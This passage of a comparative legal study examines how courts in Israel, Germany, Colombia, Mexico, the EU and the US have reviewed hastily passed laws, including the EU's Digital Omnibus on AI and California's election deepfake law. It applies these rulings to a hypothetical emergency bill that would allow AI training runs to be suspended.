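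Linde's argument mainly supports enforcing rules that already exist, such as Colombia's requirement of four debates. It gives less support to the ruling in *Quintinsky*, where the Knesset had followed its rules. Later American writers, including Victor Goldfeld, went further and argued that courts should guarantee a minimum of deliberation. Mazuz accused the majority in *Quintinsky* of borrowing Goldfeld's criteria after the court had rejected the doctrine in *Poultry Growers*.

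Navot (2006), in *Judicial Review of the Legislative Process*, argued that courts should review how laws are made and ensure "a minimal due process of lawmaking". Israeli courts already reviewed the content of laws against basic rights and fundamental principles, and she saw no reason to exempt procedure from the same kind of review. She also thought judges should show restraint and act only in proportion to the defect, as they do when they review content.

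In 1980 the American constitutional scholar John Hart Ely argued that judges should step in when the political process cannot be trusted, either because officials silence opponents or suppress votes, or because a majority persistently mistreats a minority out of hostility or prejudice. Gardbaum (2020) builds on this argument in *Comparative Political Process Theory*. He thinks other failures, including inadequate deliberation, can also justify judicial review. He points out that Ely still wanted courts to examine the laws a legislature passes, whereas some failures require courts to examine how the legislature made them.

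The theory is attractive in parliamentary systems, where the government normally controls a majority. If ministers write a bill and their own members pass it overnight, the legislature cannot check the government. Sohlberg feared that the Knesset would become a "rubber stamp".

More time may not change anything, though. The Bundestag spent two more months on the heating law and passed nearly the same text, because the coalition had already made its deal. The apartment tax is better evidence that more deliberation can change the result. Harkov reported that when the justices suggested sending the tax back to committee, it was unclear whether a majority would support it again. Sohlberg also thought a proper committee debate might have changed the law's content.

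### How much deliberation is enough

Critics object that nobody can say how much deliberation is enough. Verfassungsblog's *Macht das Bundesverfassungsgericht nun Heizungspolitik?* (2023) argued that the German constitution provides no basis for minimum periods and that the court is poorly placed to invent them. A legislature needs to know before it votes whether its timetable is lawful. It cannot tell from Sohlberg's questions, because two judges could apply them to the same debate and disagree, as he and Mazuz did.

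The objection is strong in cases like *Quintinsky* and Heilmann's, where members had some time with the text and the dispute was over whether it was enough. It is much weaker where members had no text. A Colombian judge did not have to decide whether representatives needed two days or ten to read the financing law, because they had no text to read. A court could therefore limit itself to cases where members had no real opportunity to read or discuss the final text, without setting a minimum time.

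Legislatures can also set a minimum time for deliberation themselves. Spain's lower house, for example, bars a debate unless members have had the relevant report or documents for 48 hours. Justice Esther Hayut regretted in *Quintinsky* that the Knesset had not adopted rules for accelerated bills in the 13 years since *Poultry Growers*. A fixed rule with a narrow emergency exception would be more predictable than a list of questions, though members might still have too little time for a very complex bill.

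Another worry is that opponents will create defects on purpose. They could propose thousands of amendments, walk out, and then tell a court there was no real debate. So far, judges have mostly recognized this tactic. Sohlberg focuses on whether legislators had the opportunity to participate, so a boycott does not help a challenger. In a French case that Navot describes, members of parliament complained that the Senate had refused to consider about 3,000 amendments. The Constitutional Council agreed that the Senate had restricted their right to propose amendments, but found the restriction too minor, in the circumstances, to invalidate the law.

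Temporary orders are easier to exploit. Heilmann delayed a major law by two months with a claim that the court unanimously rejected three years later. He may have been sincere, and the delay did little harm. But a member who only wanted to stop an emergency law could make the same argument, and judges with only a few days to decide cannot examine it fully. The comparison of harms gives the government some protection if it can show what harm a delay would do.

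### What the successful challenges have in common

| Law | What members had before voting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's 2003 economic package | About 170 pages, for roughly a month | Upheld |
| Israel's apartment tax | A revised draft at the start of the last committee session | Struck down |
| Germany's 2023 heating law | More than 100 pages of changes, a week before the planned vote | Vote postponed; no violation found in 2026 |
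| Colombia's financing law | No copy of the Senate's text | Struck down |
| Colombia's pension reform | The Senate's text, but no debate on it in the House | Sent back to the House |
| Mexico's electoral laws | New bills, for a few hours | Struck down |

In almost all the successful challenges, the problem was a text that arrived or changed near the end, and the total length of the process mattered less. Israel's apartment tax was struck down although it had been public for months, as was Colombia's financing law although it had already been through committees. Israel's 2003 package was upheld even though it moved quickly from beginning to end.

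The majority also usually had no convincing reason to refuse a little more time. The Mexican deputies faced no emergency, and the Knesset committee could have met again the next day. The end of a parliamentary session creates pressure, but legislators can usually extend the session or plan ahead. In March 2025, by contrast, the old Bundestag was about to lose its power to act, and the German court refused to interfere.

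Opponents had usually also complained before the vote, which made the defect easier to prove and harder for the majority to excuse as an oversight. Hayut gave particular weight to the warnings that the committee's chair had ignored.

### The sample bill under these rulings

The sample bill is more like the laws that courts struck down than the ones they upheld because of its substitute text. Its nine-day passage and single hearing would matter mainly as evidence that members had no other chance to study the final version.

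In Israel, the law would probably have survived under *Poultry Growers*. Members had an evening to read 40 pages on one subject, so it would be hard to argue that they had no practical possibility of knowing what they were voting on. Under *Quintinsky*, the result would depend on what happened the next day. If a committee spent several hours on the substitute, with officials there to explain it, the court would probably accept the law as a reasonable response to an emergency. If the sponsors went straight to a vote and refused a request for one more day, a challenger would have a good case.

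In Germany, a member of the Bundestag would have to act in the few hours between receiving the substitute and the vote. The developer could not bring this kind of claim itself, because the right to deliberate belongs to members. If a dangerous training run was due to finish within days, delaying the vote could make the law useless, and the court would probably refuse to postpone it, as it did in March 2025. If no developer was close to finishing such a run, a short delay would do little harm, and the member would have a better chance. However, the judgment of July 2026 makes it easier for the government to argue that the main claim is unfounded.

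Under Mexico's rulings, the sponsors would have to explain why they could not follow the normal procedure. A recent AI incident would be a far better explanation than López Obrador's allies had. It would not excuse a vote on a text that members had been unable to read, but an evening to read 40 pages compares well with the few hours that Mexican deputies had.

The sponsors would have most difficulty in Colombia. The constitution requires at least eight days between a bill's committee debate and its debate in the full chamber, and normally another 15 days before the second house can begin. The president can declare a bill urgent so that committees from both houses debate it together, which removes the 15-day wait but not the eight-day one. Nine days would barely be enough. If the suspension power first appeared in the substitute, no committee would have debated it, so the sponsors would have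 to send the bill back to committee and wait another eight days.

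## Missing evidence and impact assessments in EU law

The Court of Justice of the European Union checks whether legislators had enough information to judge that a law was proportionate, meaning that it burdens people no more than its aim justifies. How long they debated the law is not part of this test. A hurried EU law is therefore most at risk when nobody gathered evidence for it. In October 2024 the Court annulled a rule about trucks because legislators had lacked enough information to judge its proportionality.

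The EU has since rushed through the Digital Omnibus on AI without an impact assessment. The law, which took effect in July 2026, postpones the strictest parts of the EU's AI Act. Most of the Omnibus would probably survive a challenge, because the Court accepts almost any kind of evidence that legislators had before they voted.

Nearly all EU laws start with the European Commission, the EU's executive, which drafts them and normally writes the impact assessment. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states sit, then amend and adopt the proposal. If someone challenges the law, Parliament and the Council have to defend it, including any parts they added.

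### From missing opinions to missing evidence

The Court first struck down a hurried law because the Council had skipped a step the treaty required. In the 1970s the Council adopted most laws alone, after asking Parliament for an opinion. In March 1979 it asked for one on production quotas for isoglucose, a liquid sweetener. Parliament voted down its committee's draft opinion in May and sent the matter back to the committee, just before the first direct European elections. The Council wanted the quotas in place by 1 July, so it adopted them on 25 June without Parliament's opinion.

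In *Roquette Frères v Council* (1980), a French producer persuaded the Court to annul the Council's production quotas. The judges held that consulting Parliament lets the people take part in power through their representatives, and that a law passed without this consultation is void. The Council said it had run out of time, but it had never asked Parliament for an emergency session. In 1995 the Court excused the Council for passing a tariff regulation without Parliament's opinion, because Parliament had agreed to treat the regulation as urgent and then closed its sitting without voting on it.

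*Roquette* also shows that a procedural victory can achieve little. The Council then consulted Parliament properly, reinstated the quotas in 1981 with retroactive effect, and won when producers sued again.

The treaties do not require an impact assessment, so the Court has examined the evidence behind laws when reviewing their proportionality. On complex economic questions, judges largely let the legislature decide what is proportionate and intervene only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate. In *Spain v Council* (2006), the Court made this deference conditional on legislators showing that they actually exercised their judgment, which requires considering all the relevant facts.

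That case concerned subsidies for cotton. Under a new scheme, farmers would get 65 percent of their aid whether or not they grew cotton and 35 percent only if they did. Spain argued that many would stop growing it. The Commission had compared the profits from cotton with those from other crops but left out some labor costs, including the work of farmers and their families. No one had studied the effect on the local mills that process raw cotton. The Court annulled the scheme but kept it in force until the Council replaced it. In 2008, after the Commission had studied the effects, the Council adopted a new scheme with the same 65–35 split.

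*Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019) is the closest precedent for an emergency law. The Commission proposed stricter gun rules on 18 November 2015, five days after the terrorist attacks in Paris, without an impact assessment. The Court said that a law with significant effects should normally have one, but that legislators can do without it in special circumstances if they have enough other information to judge whether the law is proportionate. Parliament and the Council had earlier studies of Europe's gun laws, so the Court upheld the new rules.

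In *Republic of Poland v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2019), the Court of Justice of the EU explained what counts as information. Poland was challenging a directive on air pollution because, it said, the impact assessment was too vague and nobody had updated it after Parliament and the Council changed the proposal. The Court replied that legislators may use data from any source and in any form. In this case, the legislators had a computer model of each country's emissions, a series of technical reports that updated it, and a separate check of the governments' own estimates. National officials had discussed the proposal at 24 working group meetings, and Poland itself had failed to send some of the data.

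Under this test, the institutions must be able to "set out clearly and unequivocally the basic facts" behind a law. A government cannot win just by disagreeing with the data. This is hard to reconcile with the cotton case, where the Court faulted a study for what it left out. The best explanation is probably that the cotton study omitted an obviously relevant cost and no other document supplied it, whereas Poland was disputing figures that legislators had examined at length.

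### The Mobility Package ruling

In July 2020 the EU adopted the Mobility Package, a set of laws on truck drivers' working conditions and competition between haulage companies. Lithuania, Bulgaria, Romania, Cyprus, Hungary, Malta and Poland brought 15 legal actions against it. Haulage companies from these countries do much of their business in western Europe. Nine other governments, including those of France and Germany, helped defend the package.

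The Court of Justice of the EU annulled one of the disputed rules and upheld the others, according to its press release, *The Court broadly confirms the validity of the Mobility Package* (2024).

| Disputed rule | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks must return to the company's home country every eight weeks | Annulled | Parliament and the Council could not show that they had enough information to judge it |
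| Drivers may not take their long weekly rest in the truck | Upheld | The Court had already read the older law this way in 2017 |
| Companies must let drivers return home, or to base, every three or four weeks | Upheld | Drivers may still rest where they like, and companies can combine the trip with normal business |
| Companies must install new devices for recording driving time years earlier than planned | Upheld | Legislators stayed within their broad discretion |
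| After a round of domestic deliveries in another country, a truck must wait four days before doing more there | Upheld | The wait stops companies from operating there permanently, and other trips remain legal |
| Drivers on some foreign trips are entitled to the host country's pay and conditions | Upheld | The rules balance the interests involved and partly repeat older law |

The Commission proposed most of the package, but Parliament and the Council added the eight-week rule during their negotiations, after the Commission had written its impact assessment. The Commission publicly regretted that nobody had assessed the rule. The Advocate General, who advised the Court on the case, found that Parliament and the Council had not considered how the rule would affect the transport industry or the environment, according to the law firm Ellex's *Major win for Lithuanian carriers at the CJEU* (2024).

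L24's *Minister Skuodis involvement in other Member States cases challenging the Mobility Package* reported that the Commission did publish an assessment the following February, and that Lithuania's transport minister thought it confirmed his country's arguments. The Commission estimated that the empty journeys home could add millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. But the Court looks at the information legislators had when they adopted a rule, so even a favorable study would have come too late.

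Parliament and the Council lost because they were required to show what they knew and could not do so. The Court did not decide that sending trucks home was disproportionate, so the two institutions could in principle adopt the same rule again after studying it.

The rest of the judgment was much less favorable to the seven governments. The judges accepted that better conditions for drivers would cost some companies more, since they had chosen to work mainly in distant countries. Lithuania also argued that the institutions should have answered its objections and considered giving companies more time to adapt. The judges replied in *Lithuania v Parliament and Council* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2024) that legislators need not produce every document a government says is missing, because such a requirement could block the legislative process.

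The ruling came almost four years after the governments sued. By then the eight-week rule had applied for more than two and a half years, at a cost that Ellex estimated at €620 million a year. The annulment was retroactive, but haulage companies had already made the return trips the rule required.

### How the Digital Omnibus on AI passed

The AI Act took effect in August 2024, but legislators delayed its main obligations. From 2 August 2026, companies would have had to meet strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help the police. Companies were supposed to use technical standards to show that they complied, but by late 2025 those standards were behind schedule and many member states had not yet chosen regulators.

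On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. (An omnibus is a bill that amends several laws together.) It would have delayed the high-risk rules until standards or other guidance were ready, though no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission also wanted to drop companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. Companies that had decided their own systems were not high-risk would no longer have had to list them in a public database.

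Niestadt (2026) explained in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of Parliament, that the Commission wrote no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". The Commission relied instead on a staff working document that estimated savings of up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of this came from relaxing the training duty, and between €68 million and €204 million from the delay. The Commission had also invited public evidence for four weeks that autumn, before it published the text. Niestadt described its consultations as "quite brief".

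On 4 December, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU parliamentary committees challenge process for AI law amendments* that two parliamentary committees had challenged the plans for passing the bill. By March, there were doubts about whether the two lead committees had time to consider other committees' opinions before voting, according to Szczepanski (2026) in *AI Omnibus*. The lead committees voted on 18 March as planned. Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March and began talks with the Council that day.

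The negotiators had hoped to finish in April but disagreed about AI in regulated products (Mondaq, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). They reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, 2026, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*), six days before the deadline it postponed.

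The final text differs from the proposal in several ways:

- The high-risk rules now start on fixed dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, whether or not the standards are ready.
- Companies must still take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI.
- Companies must still list systems that they have judged not to be high-risk, but with less information.
- AI in machinery mostly falls under machinery safety law instead of the AI Act's own requirements.
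- The law bans AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if their makers intend this or have not taken reasonable precautions against it.

The whole process took about eight months, compared with more than three years for the original AI Act. That is quick for the EU, but legislators had far more time than they would have for the sample bill.

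### Whether an impact assessment was necessary

The Commission argued that its changes were too narrow to offer several options worth comparing. It also had a practical reason to hurry, because without standards, companies would have had to meet the high-risk requirements in August 2026 without knowing exactly how. Legislators explained in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that the late standards and missing regulators had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

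The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) rejected the claim that the changes were technical. It argued that the Commission could at least have compared them with leaving the law alone, and considered how a delay would affect the people the rules protect. The Commission had counted what companies would save but almost none of the costs. For example, it estimated that ending registration for systems judged not to be high-risk would save €100 per company, or €148,500 a year in total, but did not consider how much harder it would be for regulators to supervise systems they did not know about. The centre warned that these gaps left the proposal open to a challenge for being disproportionate.

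EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, objected that the Commission had relied heavily on "reality check" meetings with industry for its evidence and made little use of the advisory forum that the AI Act provides for. The groups supported action against sexual deepfakes but thought negotiators had rushed the new bans into the wrong law. The AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices.

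The critics are right that the delay was more than a technical change. Someone whom a hiring system wrongly rejects in early 2027 will lack protections that the original law promised. The Commission could have proposed a shorter delay, or one limited to areas without standards. But a full assessment normally comes with a 12-week public consultation, and by November 2025 there was probably too little time to complete both and hold a vote before August 2026. The Commission could have avoided this problem by starting earlier, since the standards were already late in spring 2025.

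### The Ombudsman's inquiry into urgent proposals

The Commission has its own guidelines for preparing laws, known as the Better Regulation rules. They call for an impact assessment and a public consultation when a proposal is likely to have significant effects and there is more than one option. The Commission can make exceptions for "political urgency", which the rules do not define.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined how the Commission had used this exception. Her inquiry covered three other proposals, on companies' sustainability duties, migrant smuggling and farm subsidies. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) found maladministration:

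- On sustainability, the Commission gave its own departments less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment. They normally get at least ten working days.
- On migrant smuggling, it had no written record of a decision to skip the impact assessment.
- On farm subsidies, it consulted only the four main farming organizations. It published its evidence seven months after the law had passed.

Anjinho accepted that the Commission must sometimes act quickly. But it had interpreted urgency so broadly that any proposal could qualify if its political leaders wanted it to. She asked for a definition, and in April 2026 the Commission listed four things it would consider:

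- an actual or expected shock or crisis
- the likely consequences of not acting immediately
- legal deadlines
- a political context that creates a need for urgent action

The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed the inquiry in June, but she was not satisfied. She thought "political context" was too vague and could make urgent lawmaking the norm. The Commission promised to publish its evidence within three months of making an urgent proposal, but Parliament and the Council could have passed the law by then, as the farm law took only two months.

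The AI omnibus would have met the criterion on legal deadlines, because the high-risk rules were about to apply. But the EU had set that deadline itself, so the criterion is easier to meet than it seems. In South Africa's land case, the Constitutional Court refused to accept a similar deadline as proof of urgency.

None of this makes a law invalid. The Ombudsman can criticize and recommend, but only the Court of Justice can annul an EU law. The Better Regulation rules state that they are not legally binding. Anjinho pointed out that an institution needs good reasons to depart from rules it publishes for itself, but the case law she relied on concerns administrative decisions. Parliament and the Council, which adopt the laws, have not bound themselves to follow the Commission's guidelines. In the Polish case, the Court held that even their agreement with the Commission on better lawmaking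 created no firm duty to update an impact assessment.

A challenger cannot simply sue over a bad impact assessment, but has to attack the resulting law. In *Global Legal Action Network and CAN-Europe v European Commission* (2026), a General Court of the EU case about climate targets, the Commission argued that an impact assessment is a staff document with no binding legal effect. An Ombudsman's report can still help, because she can inspect internal files and find out what evidence the Commission had and when. If she found that the first study of a measure came after the vote, Parliament and the Council would struggle to prove that they had relied on other facts.

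### Who can still challenge the omnibus

The deadline for a direct challenge to the omnibus was 19 October 2026. The treaty allows two months, but the Court's rules start the count 14 days after publication and add ten days at the end. The omnibus was published on 24 July, so the two months ended on 7 October and the extra ten days on 17 October. That was a Saturday, which moved the deadline to the following Monday. By the same calculation, governments filed several of the Mobility Package actions on the last possible day.

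It is unclear whether any government sued over the omnibus in time, because the Court announces new cases in the Official Journal, often weeks after receiving them. The strongest critics were digital rights and consumer groups. They would have needed a government to sue on their behalf, and the Council, where the governments sit, had just approved the law.

No such deadline applies to someone who argues during a case in a national court that the omnibus is invalid. The main exception is for people who clearly could have sued directly and did not. Since *Foto-Frost* (1987), a national judge who takes seriously an argument that an EU law is invalid must send the question to the Court of Justice and may not strike down the law alone.

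Suppose a hiring system rejects an applicant in 2027, and the applicant complains to a national regulator that the system's maker ignored the high-risk requirements. The regulator would reply that those requirements do not apply until December of that year. The applicant could challenge that reply in court, arguing that the delay is invalid and the original date still applies. But a ruling would probably come after the new date had passed, and the Court of Justice might also protect companies that had relied on the delay.

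A company that makes an image generator is more likely to sue. If a regulator fined it under the new ban on sexual deepfakes, it could challenge the ban in its defense. Fines for banned AI practices can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, so the company would have good reason to pay for a long case.

### How the omnibus compares with the truck rule

The delay has the strongest evidence behind it. Legislators knew that the standards were late, and they had the Commission's savings estimates and the replies to its consultations. They could also use the impact assessment for the original AI Act, which covered the risks of these systems and the cost of regulating them. A challenger would rely on the cotton case and argue that the new estimates counted companies' savings but not the harm to other people. But the EU's data protection authorities had warned about that harm before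 the vote, so legislators had both sides of the argument and the Court would probably accept the delay.

The ban on sexual deepfakes resembles the truck rule more closely, because negotiators added it to the Commission's proposal. The preamble explains that legislators thought the ban proportionate because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people, and because companies that did not design their systems to make such images need only take reasonable precautions. Parliament and the Council would still have to support this explanation with evidence of what they knew about these systems and the available safeguards. That should be easy, because the abuse was already widely documented.

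The machinery change is the most open to legal challenge. The Commission had proposed amending the AI Act and an aviation law, and the negotiators added the machinery regulation. EDRi blamed the addition on intense pressure from industry and the German government. Business groups had written to Parliament and the Council in March to complain about overlapping rules, but a letter about companies' costs provides little information about workers' safety. If legislators had no better information on safety, they would be in much the same position as they were with the trucks.

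Even then, a challenge would be harder to win, because the eight-week rule imposed a large cost on haulage companies, while the machinery change relieves companies of obligations. Proportionality mainly protects people from burdens, so a worker would probably have to show that the change weakened a right, such as the right to safe working conditions. If the worker succeeded, the Court could annul the machinery provisions and leave the rest of the omnibus in force.

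### The sample bill as an EU regulation

EU institutions can move almost as fast as the sponsors of the sample bill. On 13 March 2020 the Commission proposed redirecting EU funds to the fight against Covid-19, and the law was ready 17 days later. An AI law passed in nine days would still face a procedural obstacle, however strong its evidence. The AI Act and the omnibus rest on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. Before using that power, legislators must consult the Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, workers and other groups. They can set the committee a deadline, but under the treaty it must be at least a month.

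If the committee answered early, the sponsors could go ahead. If they voted on the ninth day without waiting for its answer, a court could well apply *Roquette* and annul the whole law. The EU is therefore one of the few places where the sample bill's timetable could itself be unlawful.

If the sponsors did consult the committee, the lack of an impact assessment would not invalidate the law. The gun case shows that legislators can skip one after an attack, and a serious AI incident is a comparable reason to do so. The sponsors would still need some facts, which witnesses could supply at the two-hour hearing by explaining what the model had done and why stopping a training run would reduce the danger.

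The substitute text would have the same problem as the truck rule. If the power to suspend training first appeared the evening before the vote, the hearing would not have covered it. Parliament and the Council would need to show that they had information about what a 90-day pause costs a developer, and whether a shorter pause or closer monitoring would work as well. The Court accepts this information in any form, so a ten-page memo might be enough. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, could write one overnight and send it out with the new text, but a memo written after the vote would not help.

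A developer probably could not challenge the regulation directly, but it could challenge an order to suspend its training run. If the Commission issued the order, the developer would go to the General Court, the EU's lower court, and argue that the regulation behind the order was invalid. It would also ask the court to lift the order during the case. EU judges grant this only if the applicant would otherwise suffer serious harm that money cannot repair, and they rarely count lost revenue. The training run would therefore probably stay paused for the full 90 days, even if the developer eventually won.

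## How a thin record weakens a law in rights cases

The EU's Court of Justice can annul a rule because legislators knew too little when they adopted it. American courts have no such general test, but when a law restricts certain constitutional rights, the government has to justify the restriction with evidence. A legislature that hurried may have gathered little. It may have heard no evidence that the danger was real, or never compared its measure with milder ones.

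In these cases the challenger attacks the law's content, and haste matters only because it leaves the law hard to defend. Scholars call this semiprocedural review, in which a court reviews a law's content but the quality of the legislature's deliberation or evidence affects the result. *Semiprocedural judicial review* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2012) compares it with purely procedural review, in which a court asks only whether the legislature took the required steps, and purely substantive review, in which a court asks only whether the content is acceptable. A carelessly made law can survive purely substantive review.

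In the United States, the evidence a government needs to defend a law depends on the level of scrutiny. Laws that restrict speech because of its content get strict scrutiny, so the government must prove that they serve a compelling interest and that nothing less restrictive would work. Laws that burden speech for other reasons usually get intermediate scrutiny, which requires them to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Ordinary economic laws get almost no scrutiny. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said that legislators may base such laws on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data".

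### Evidence of danger and of alternatives

In 1988 Congress banned indecent recorded phone messages, known as dial-a-porn, to protect children. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had spent years devising milder safeguards, such as access codes and credit card payment. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down the ban on indecent messages. The government argued that courts should defer to Congress's judgment that the safeguards were inadequate. But the justices found only conclusory statements by the ban's supporters, and no evidence of how well the FCC's latest rules worked.

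Justice Scalia agreed with the result but denied that Congress needs a legislative record. He wrote that the Constitution requires only a vote, and that Congress may pass a law without committee reports, floor debates "or even consideration".

The *Turner Broadcasting* cases concerned a 1992 law, passed after three years of hearings, that made cable companies carry local television stations. In 1994 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, and Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that judges owe "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress" because legislators often have to act before the evidence is complete. The Court still sent the case back because the evidence did not yet show that local stations would be in real trouble without the law. The two sides spent another 18 months gathering tens of thousands of pages of evidence. In 1997 the Court upheld the law by five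 votes to four, finding that Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence.

The justices considered the new material as well as what Congress had seen. This is a big advantage for an American government defending a hurried law that EU institutions don't have. Even so, three years of hearings had not been enough when the justices first considered the case.

### Why the TikTok law survived

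The law that forced the sale of TikTok moved through the House about as fast as the sample bill. Members introduced it on 5 March 2024, a committee approved it 50 to 0 two days later, and the House passed it on 13 March. Congress enacted a revised version in April as part of a supplemental appropriations act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok v. Garland* (2024). The law barred companies from distributing or updating the app in the United States after 19 January 2025 unless it was free of Chinese control.

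TikTok complained that Congress had made no findings and had ignored a milder option, a security agreement it had offered the government. The D.C. Circuit (2024) rejected both complaints. It quoted Scalia's remark from *Sable* and held that Congress need not compile the kind of record an agency does. It also found that members knew about the proposed agreement. Officials had briefed congressional committees several times during the negotiations, and TikTok had lobbied hard against the bill, including with a pop-up message in its app that prompted a huge number of calls to Congress.

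In the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), all nine justices upheld the law as it applied to TikTok. The evidence was much older than the bill. President Trump had identified the app as a security threat in 2020, and officials had negotiated with its owner, ByteDance, throughout 2021 and 2022. So although the House committee had the bill for only days, it could recount five years of government action in its report. Unlike in *Sable*, the government could also explain why it had rejected the milder option, in this case an agreement with ByteDance. The D.C. Circuit noted that officials had held dozens of meetings and considered scores of drafts before giving up on one.

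The national-security setting also helped the government. It had no proof that China had used ByteDance to obtain Americans' data, but the justices accepted its prediction that China might. They gave "substantial respect" to the government's judgment in an area where information is hard to get. Because they saw the law as aimed at data collection rather than at what people posted on the app, they applied only intermediate scrutiny, so the government did not have to show that a forced sale was the least restrictive option.

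The lower level of scrutiny made the case easier but may not have decided it, since the D.C. Circuit had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law. Both courts relied partly on sworn statements that officials had prepared for the lawsuit. (The Supreme Court did not consider the classified evidence.)

The case is good authority that Congress can restrict a speech platform after a very short debate. It is weaker support for legislating without preparation, because the executive branch had already done years of work. The justices also moved quickly, hearing the case on 10 January and ruling a week later, and they stressed that their analysis was narrow. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that, with so few days, he could not "profess the kind of certainty" he would have liked.

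### California's election deepfake law

California's AB 2839 passed more slowly but failed in court. Legislators introduced it in February 2024, and it went through committees in both houses. Governor Newsom signed it on 17 September, seven weeks before the presidential election, and it took effect immediately. It let almost anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content sue whoever had distributed it. The content had to be digitally made or altered, look authentic, and be likely to harm a candidate's prospects or undermine confidence in the result.

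Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued within minutes of the signing. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law on 2 October, and California did not appeal that order, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. In August 2025, Mendez made the injunction permanent for Kohls and two other plaintiffs in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025).

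The legislative record helped the state on one question, whether California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. Mendez accepted that it did, partly because the legislature's findings cited real examples, such as calls in which a fake Joe Biden voice told New Hampshire voters to stay away from the polls.

The state said much less about alternatives. Mendez found that it had not shown that it explored any "before jumping to complete censorship". He suggested limiting the law to false statements about when and where to vote, letting only the injured candidates sue, or paying for public education. California's expert argued that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counter. The plaintiffs' expert answered that crowdsourced fact-checks were already working on a large scale, and Mendez found no substantial evidence that these would be inadequate.

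Better evidence on alternatives would not have saved the law, however. It punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate and allowed those that helped one, which Mendez called viewpoint discrimination. He also found it too vague; the state's lawyer would not tell him whether it covered the Harris parody.

The law therefore failed much more because of its breadth than because of haste. Mendez never mentioned how quickly it had passed, and its taking effect immediately mattered mainly because Kohls could sue right away. Haste may have contributed to one defect. Kohls's lawyers say that legislators, working with the governor's office, replaced an exemption for satire with a requirement to add a disclaimer. Mendez found that the disclaimer would fill the entire screen in many videos. A hearing on that change might have exposed the problem, but the law had several other defects.

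California did appeal in September 2025, but the briefs that followed concerned a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove such content. Mendez had ruled that a federal statute protecting platforms from liability for users' posts overrode it. The evidence for AB 2655 is also in dispute. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* quoted the challengers' argument that the state had not proved that the targeted content "has ever deceived a single voter". FIRE and TechFreedom's *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) likewise accused California of acting without evidence of an existing problem. That accusation is too strong if the Biden calls count as evidence, but those calls reached voters by phone, and AB 2655 regulates online platforms.

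### Other challenges to AI laws

Other states' deepfake laws have had mixed results. In September 2026, Susan Watters, a federal judge in Montana, ruled for a political committee accused under a new deepfake law (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).

Relying on evidence gathered after enactment is risky, as a Minnesota case shows. Kohls and a state legislator challenged the state's deepfake law in 2024. The state submitted a statement by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford misinformation expert. Hancock had used an AI model to help prepare it, and as a result it cited articles that did not exist. In January 2025 the judge excluded the statement but still refused to block the law, because it did not cover Kohls's labeled parodies and the legislator had waited too long to sue.

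Disclosure laws may be easier to defend. A trial judge refused to block a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data, and the developer xAI appealed. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reported that the state was defending the law as serving "an important governmental interest" in transparency, a phrase from the intermediate scrutiny test. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) that even a transparency law gets strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech. How much evidence a state needs to defend a law like SB 53 could therefore depend on whether the safety reports it requires count as commercial speech.

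Challengers also need evidence if they want a court to strike down an entire provision. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit partly lifted an injunction against California's online child-safety law, which is not an AI law. Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026) quoted the court as saying that "on the record before us" it could not find the age-estimation rule unconstitutional on its face. An AI developer that sues within days of enactment may have the same difficulty, because nobody will know yet how the regulator will use its powers.

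### Parliamentary debate at the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, sometimes considers the quality of a parliament's debate when it decides whether a restriction on a right is proportionate. In *Hirst v United Kingdom (No 2)* (2005), a prisoner challenged the British law that barred convicted prisoners from voting. The judges found a violation by twelve votes to five, mainly because the ban applied to every convicted prisoner regardless of crime or sentence. They added that there was "no evidence that Parliament has ever sought to weigh the competing interests". The law dated back to 1870 and had not been rushed, but Parliament had kept renewing it without much discussion.

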